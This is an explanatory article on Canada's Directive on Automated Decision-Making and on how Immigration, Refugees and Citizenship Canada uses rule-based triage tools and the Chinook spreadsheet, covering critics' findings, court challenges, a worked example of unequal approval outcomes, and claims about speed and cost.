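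Under the 2023 text, the Treasury Board could respond to non-compliance with any measure that it considered appropriate and that the Financial Administration Act allowed. A separate compliance framework sets out consequences for institutions and individual officials. The fourth review proposed deleting the directive's section on consequences because the Policy on Service and Digital already covered the subject, so the sanctions would still apply.

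The Treasury Board is not known to have imposed sanctions over this Directive. The Secretariat's overview of the fourth review, which aimed to "increase and verify" compliance, proposed more reporting and mentioned no past penalty. This is weak evidence, since the government could deal with a department privately, though a private sanction would do little to deter other departments.

Clients also cannot rely on the Directive as they could on a statute. Mabkhout's *Directive*, a legal paper that uses the Canadian rules as its main example, describes government directives as useful for guiding officials' discretion but not truly legally binding. A farmer who received no explanation would probably do better to argue that the department had breached procedural fairness, and to cite the Directive as evidence of what the government considers fair.

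Button also lists the lack of independent enforcement among the Directive's limitations. The department scores the system, picks the reviewers and signs the compliance summary, which is then read by another part of the same government.

### Published assessments and the AI Register

Outsiders can also use the federal AI Register to look for missing assessments. The Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government*, updated in October 2026, describes the Register as covering AI systems in use across the government. The Register and the list of AIAs on the Open Government Portal cover different things, so subtracting the number of AIAs from the number of registered systems does not give the number of departments breaking the rules.

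Many federal AI systems do not make decisions about people. Macdonald's examples of AI in the public service include software that detects marine mammals in aerial and satellite images and a search tool for agricultural information. Neither would normally need an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA).

Some systems that need an AIA run on fixed rules, so they might not belong on a register of AI systems. A language model with one Register entry might need several AIAs. Systems from before April 2020 do not need an AIA if they have not been modified.

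Checking the Register entry by entry is more useful than comparing two totals. If a system meets the Directive's five conditions, it should have an AIA on the portal, and if it doesn't, someone can ask the department why. This takes much longer, and it depends on the Register describing each system in enough detail to show what it does.

### The setting in late 2026

The government is trying to use much more AI while these checks are still developing. Its March 2025 strategy for the public service aims to speed up adoption. Macdonald's presentation describes plans for an AI centre of expertise, common access to tools, and a "think AI" approach in departments' planning and funding requests. The strategy covers all adaptive AI, whether or not it affects a decision about a client, so it includes many systems the Directive leaves out. It does not cover the fixed-rule systems that the Directive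 includes.

The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027* includes the principle of informing clients and public servants when and how the government uses AI. This goes further than the 2023 version of the Directive, which required no notice at Level I. A principle in a strategy is easier to set aside than a Treasury Board requirement, so it still matters what happens to the Level I notice proposal.

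Budget pressure makes automation more attractive. Button reports that the 2025 federal budget included plans to cut roughly 40,000 public service positions. Because human decisions at Level III take staff time, a department with fewer officers has a reason to prefer a Level II result.

Responsibility for the Directive does not appear to have moved to Digital Transformation Canada, the new agency that will take over some of the Secretariat's functions. The Secretariat currently writes the strategy for adopting AI and also oversees compliance with the limits on it. Transferring only the work of promoting AI would leave a separate body to check the results, but if the Directive moved too, the new agency would do both.

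## Automation in immigration processing and what critics found

IRCC has published more AIAs than any other federal department, according to its *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the immigration minister. By June 2025, departments had published 26 AIAs, 11 of them from IRCC, according to Tao's *Fair Process* (2025). IRCC rated all 11 systems as moderate impact (Level II). Tao is an immigration lawyer and critic of the department whose thesis draws on internal files obtained through access to information requests.

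### The route of a visitor visa application

When a woman in Manila applies to visit her sister, IRCC's software first checks her file against rules written by experienced officers. The software uses these rules to identify complicated cases and sends them straight to an officer. Bellissimo Law Group told a House of Commons committee that neither the public nor the deciding officers have access to the rules.

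A second set of rules, which IRCC derived from past decisions, sorts the remaining files into three tiers. According to Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, the department built the rules for China using software that tried millions of combinations of applicants' characteristics and kept those reliably associated with approval or refusal. The result was a decision tree, a sequence of either-or questions that ends in a classification. One question might be whether Canada has approved the applicant for a visit in the past ten years.

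Tier 1 is for routine files, and IRCC set its threshold at a 99% approval rate, according to internal documents that Tao obtained. In the China model, five rules identified Tier 1 files and another 159 separated Tier 2 from Tier 3. IRCC built Tier 3 around a 40% refusal rate and put the remaining files in Tier 2.

If the Manila applicant is placed in Tier 1, the software approves her eligibility. Otherwise an officer assesses it. In both cases an officer then checks whether she is admissible and makes the final decision. That officer can overturn the automatic approval, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. The department keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud and says its staff control every change to them.

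### How the tools spread

IRCC started in 2018 with models for online applications from China and India. In January 2022 it updated both models and added a third for all other countries. IRCC (2022) announced that the AIA had rated the system as moderate impact. Part of the reasoning behind that rating was that these applicants were not particularly vulnerable because only their travel plans were at stake. Tao objects that this overlooks people visiting close family and people who need a visa to reach Canada and claim refugee protection.

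The National Research Council, a federal research agency, peer-reviewed this tool in 2018, before the Directive existed. The government acknowledges on the portal that the review does not cover everything in the Directive. IRCC published the review in January 2025, three years after the AIA and nine months after the deadline for existing systems to meet the 2023 peer review rules.

Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report in *Is This Not Enough?* that the Council praised the decision tree for its transparency and endorsed retraining the models every three months. The Council also recommended experimenting with more complex models, such as neural networks, but IRCC kept the decision trees because they were easier to explain. The Council examined a model trained on three years of applications from China, so its review provides no evidence about the 2022 model that would sort the Manila application.

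At least one later IRCC tool, for the youth work and travel program International Experience Canada, received a fuller review. In the *Peer review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, data scientists at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, set out to validate the AIA itself, as well as the system's quality, safeguards and remaining risks.

The table gives some of the tools that followed the first visa models. The descriptions come from IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*.

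| Launch | Applications | Source of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2021 | Spouses and partners in Canada | Officers and past data |
| October 2022 | Visitors asking to stay longer | Officers and past data |
| Late 2023 | International Experience Canada work permits | Officers only |
| May 2024 | Spouses and partners overseas | Officers and past data |

All four approve eligibility in routine cases and leave the final decision to an officer. The model for study permit extensions, whose AIA appeared on the Open Government Portal on 12 November 2025, does the same. But software can give final approval to some emergency travel applications from Ukrainians and to electronic travel authorizations, which most air travellers from visa-exempt countries need.

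### Chinook

Much of the public argument has been about Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that puts information from many applications into one spreadsheet so that an officer can read them together and process them in batches. It does not approve anyone's eligibility. IRCC began using it in 2018, but most immigration lawyers first heard of it from an affidavit in a case about a refused study permit, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools leads lawyers*.

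IRCC says that Chinook contains no AI and does not make or recommend decisions. The Directive could still apply, because its scope does not depend on AI and includes summaries of client files. Chinook also supplies standard refusal wording and lets officers set "risk indicators" to find applications of concern. Tao found that the Secretariat had warned IRCC that risk flags in Chinook might count as automated decision-making. IRCC now lists an AIA as "in progress" for a spreadsheet tool that matches Chinook's description.

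Critics worry that officers refuse applicants after reading only a row in a Chinook spreadsheet. Chinook displays a message telling officers that it does not replace reading the documents, and that they should write their own note if the standard note does not fit. IRCC deletes the spreadsheets daily, which makes it hard to check whether officers follow this advice.

### "Bots at the Gate"

The best-known criticism came before most of these tools existed. The University of Toronto's Citizen Lab and International Human Rights Program published *Bots at the Gate* (Gill and Molnar, 2018) on 26 September 2018. The report examined government statements, policies, drafts and records, and compared Canada with countries such as Australia and the United Kingdom. The two groups had filed 27 access to information requests that February and were still waiting for the answers when the report was published.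 It therefore had evidence of what the government was trying or planning, but little evidence of how applicants had fared.

The human rights argument starts with the applicants, who often have weaker legal protection than citizens and less access to legal expertise, and so are less able to correct a mistake. An MP later quoted in Parliament a passage saying that error or bias could lead to a refugee's torture or death (openparliament.ca). The International Human Rights Program's *Canada's Adoption of AI in Immigration Raises Serious Rights Implications* (2018) adds that a model could use religion, appearance or travel patterns as a stand-in for relevant evidence, hiding discrimination inside a seemingly neutral tool. Gill and Molnar concluded that automation threatened the rights to privacy, due process and freedom from discrimination.

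The argument is stronger for refugee claims than for tourist visits. IRCC has denied automating decisions on humanitarian applications or on the risks people would face if Canada removed them. But the visitor visa tool does take travel patterns into account, since a previous approved visit helps a file count as routine.

The report made seven recommendations, and the Directive, which followed six months later, met some of them in part.

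| Recommendation in 2018 | What the Directive did |
|---|---|
| Publish a detailed, continuing report on every automated system in immigration | Partly met: departments publish an AIA for each covered system, but can keep its rules secret |
| Freeze new systems until existing ones comply with a government-wide standard | Not met: departments could keep building, and had a year to comply |
| Adopt a binding standard for new and existing systems | Partly met: it binds departments, but exempts unmodified systems from before April 2020 |
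| Create an independent oversight body | Not met: the Secretariat oversees compliance |
| Set a public method for deciding which processes are suitable for automation | Partly met: the AIA grades risk, but no score rules a system out |
| Publish all source code by default, including suppliers' code | Partly met, then probably reversed: the 2023 text covered only custom code that the government owned |
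| Launch a task force with academics and civil society | Not met: the Secretariat consults outsiders during reviews instead |

The exemption for older systems covers the one that can approve electronic travel authorizations without an officer. IRCC lists no AIA for this system because it developed it before AIAs existed.

### Unequal results without a machine refusal

IRCC's main reply to critics is that its tools never refuse an application or recommend refusal. Nothing in the published record contradicts this for visitor visas, but this limit is IRCC's own policy. The Directive lets a Level II system make decisions without human involvement, and the immigration statute, which allows automated systems to make decisions, does not distinguish approvals from refusals.

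A tool that can only approve may still treat groups unequally. For example, suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, all eligible and admissible. The tool approves 600 people in the first group and 300 in the second, perhaps because fewer people in the second have visited Canada before. If officers assess everyone else and wrongly refuse one in five, they refuse 80 people in the first group and 140 in the second.

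| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by the tool | 600 | 300 |
| Left for officers | 400 | 700 |
| Approved by officers (80%) | 320 | 560 |
| **Total approved** | **920** | **860** |
| **Refused** | **80** | **140** |

The second group had 75% more refusals, even though the tool refused nobody and the officers were equally strict with both groups. The 30-percentage-point difference in the tool's approval rates, multiplied by the officers' 20% error rate, gives a gap of 6 points, or 60 people. The gap would disappear only if the tool approved equal shares of both groups or officers never refused an eligible person.

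IRCC could correctly answer that both groups in this example are better off with the tool, since each would have had 800 approvals if officers had assessed everyone. But this assumes that officers treat the remaining files as they did before. If they became suspicious of those files and approved only 70% of them, the first group would still have 880 approvals, but the second would have 790, fewer than without the tool.

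The department tries to prevent this by withholding the tool's analysis from officers. It also teaches them that the lack of automatic approval is not a reason to refuse a file. But Tao points out that an officer who has to assess a file's eligibility can infer that it was not in Tier 1.

The Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which IRCC launched in 2023, could create a gap in another way. It looks for patterns in past fraud, and IRCC uses them to choose new applications for extra verification. People review the results in a two-step process, and IRCC does not give the tool's output directly to deciding officers. But if officers check one group's files more often, they will probably find more problems in them, even if the group is no more dishonest than any other.

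### How IRCC looks for bias

Before launch, lawyers assess the rules against the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, migration officers check that they are relevant to the program, and analysts check that they group files sensibly. IRCC's *Using technology responsibly* says the department also monitors its tools for unintended effects on groups that the Charter protects. The document gives no measured results, such as approval rates by nationality for people with similar files.

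One of IRCC's main checks would miss the gap in the example. IRCC sends some of the applications that the tool selects for automatic approval (10%, according to Tao) to officers for a full review. This can show that the tool approves people too easily, but the gap comes from eligible people whom the tool passed over, and this check doesn't cover them. To find the gap, IRCC would have to compare how often the tool passes over eligible people in different groups and follow their files to the final decision.

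Petra Molnar, who co-wrote "Bots at the Gate", has also objected that a system that learns from past decisions can repeat their bias. IRCC replied, according to Daily Hive, that staff make sure the results are consistent with full human review. That is a useful test of accuracy, but a model that reproduced officers' bias would still pass it.

The only hint of a measured difference concerns Chinook. Tao reports that IRCC had early data suggesting a discrepancy in outcomes but had not released its analysis by August 2025. Without knowing which groups differed or by how much, outsiders cannot tell whether Chinook was the cause.

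### What applicants write on Reddit

Das and colleagues compared the visitor visa AIA and the 2018 peer review with applicants' own accounts. On 23 September 2025 they collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration, the oldest from June 2021. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics. Three were specifically about visitor visas, covering refusals, delays, and when and how to apply. The researchers closely analysed the posts in these three topics, which numbered roughly 160, or about 5% of the collection.

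The study's title comes from a Reddit post about a man who wanted to change planes in Canada. An officer refused him a transit visa, partly for insufficient funds, although he had reported C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. His friend asked, "Is this not enough?" Das and colleagues found many similar attempts to guess the hidden standard. Applicants had only a generic refusal letter and each other's stories to go on, while experts could follow the decision tree.

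Applicants also wondered whether their passport or a US visa would affect their treatment. The AIA discusses bias testing by gender but barely covers nationality or wealth. IRCC assessed the tool as having "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms, but one woman wrote that she needed her parents' help before her baby arrived in November. If a delay makes parents miss a birth, a later approval cannot make up for it, so the AIA's treatment of refusals as reversible seems too generous.

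The study does not show that the triage tool caused any of this. Reddit users are not a representative sample, as the researchers acknowledge, and the data did not include deleted posts. Some of the posts they quote are about other permits. Officers refused the applications, and vague letters and long waits would confuse people even without any software.

Applicants often cannot tell whether automated sorting affected their case, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. In July 2025 IRCC began a pilot that sends officers' decision notes with refusal letters. Tao welcomes the idea in principle but points out that the notes do not disclose whether the officer used Chinook.

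### Challenges in the Federal Court

Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian citizen, applied for a work permit to start an elevator business in Canada. An officer refused him, citing speculative revenue projections and a lack of evidence of potential clients. Haghshenas argued that the decision was unfair because it relied on AI in the form of Chinook.

The Federal Court rejected that argument in *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023). Justice Henry Brown accepted that the decision "had input assembled by artificial intelligence" but found that a visa officer had made it. He said the court had to decide whether the decision was reasonable, and that letting the use of AI change the answer would "elevate process over substance". He also held that the duty of fairness in such cases is at the low end of the spectrum. The case was a poor test of the technology because IRCC denies that Chinook is AI, and Tao doubts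 that the officer used it on this file.

Later rulings mostly followed the same approach. In *Jamali* (2023), the court called the applicant's claims about weak human oversight of Chinook speculative. In *Luk* (2024), Justice Aylen held that using algorithms or AI to process applications is not in itself unfair. *Mehrara* (2024) concerned how much applicants may know about the technology, and Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the answer as "not much at all". Applicants have difficulty providing the evidence the court wants because IRCC deletes the software's records or keeps them secret. However, IRCC often discloses on the file that an officer used Chinook, and Tao cites *Pjetracaj* (2025) as an example.

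These challenges focused on Chinook. The triage models are probably harder to contest, because the court reviews the reasons an officer gives each refused applicant. In the example, each of the 140 refusals in the second group could look reasonable by itself, and the gap between the groups would appear only in statistics that no applicant has. Tao also noted in August 2025 that nobody had yet litigated whether the 2015 law allowing automated decisions covers machine learning. The Canadian Bar Association has asked for binding rules in the immigration statute itself, including notice, human review and regular audits.

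### Speed and the case for the tools

IRCC's main claim about speed is that its system allows routine visitor visa files to be assessed 87% faster. In *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), the department specifies that this figure refers to assessing eligibility. If that step once took ten minutes, it would now take about 80 seconds, but the file could still wait weeks for an officer to check admissibility.

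The evidence that automation shortens total waiting times is weaker. The Auditor General compared applications from spouses in Canada in 2023, and Tao reads the results as showing only a minor difference between automated and manual eligibility assessment. The automated files were also the routine ones, which might have moved faster anyway. When the new model's AIA appeared, Immigration News Canada reported an average wait of 162 days for study permit extensions, which can serve as a baseline for judging the model later.

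The cost has been modest. IRCC spent about $15 million on advanced analytics over five years, during which the system helped process more than a million visa applications. That is less than $15 per application, even if the whole amount went to this one tool.

IRCC argues in *How we use advanced analytics, automation and other technologies* that waits would grow without such tools. In a 2021 paper that Tao discusses, Michelle Mann of the Department of Justice and Patrick McEvenue of IRCC argued that temporary visas were a good place for automation because the need was greatest there, the data were best and the stakes were lower than in permanent residence or humanitarian cases. Legal scholar Teresa Scassa lists lower costs and greater speed among the benefits of automated decisions, but asks whether governments pursue automation mainly to save money or to make better and fairer decisions.

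Fairness is another argument for automation, since officers make mistakes and vary in their judgments. In the two-group example, the tool prevented the refusal of 120 eligible people in the first group and 60 in the second. Das and colleagues object that faster processing mostly benefits people whose cases were already easy. IRCC answers that automation frees officers to work on harder files. The department could support that claim by publishing waiting times for complex applications before and after January 2022.
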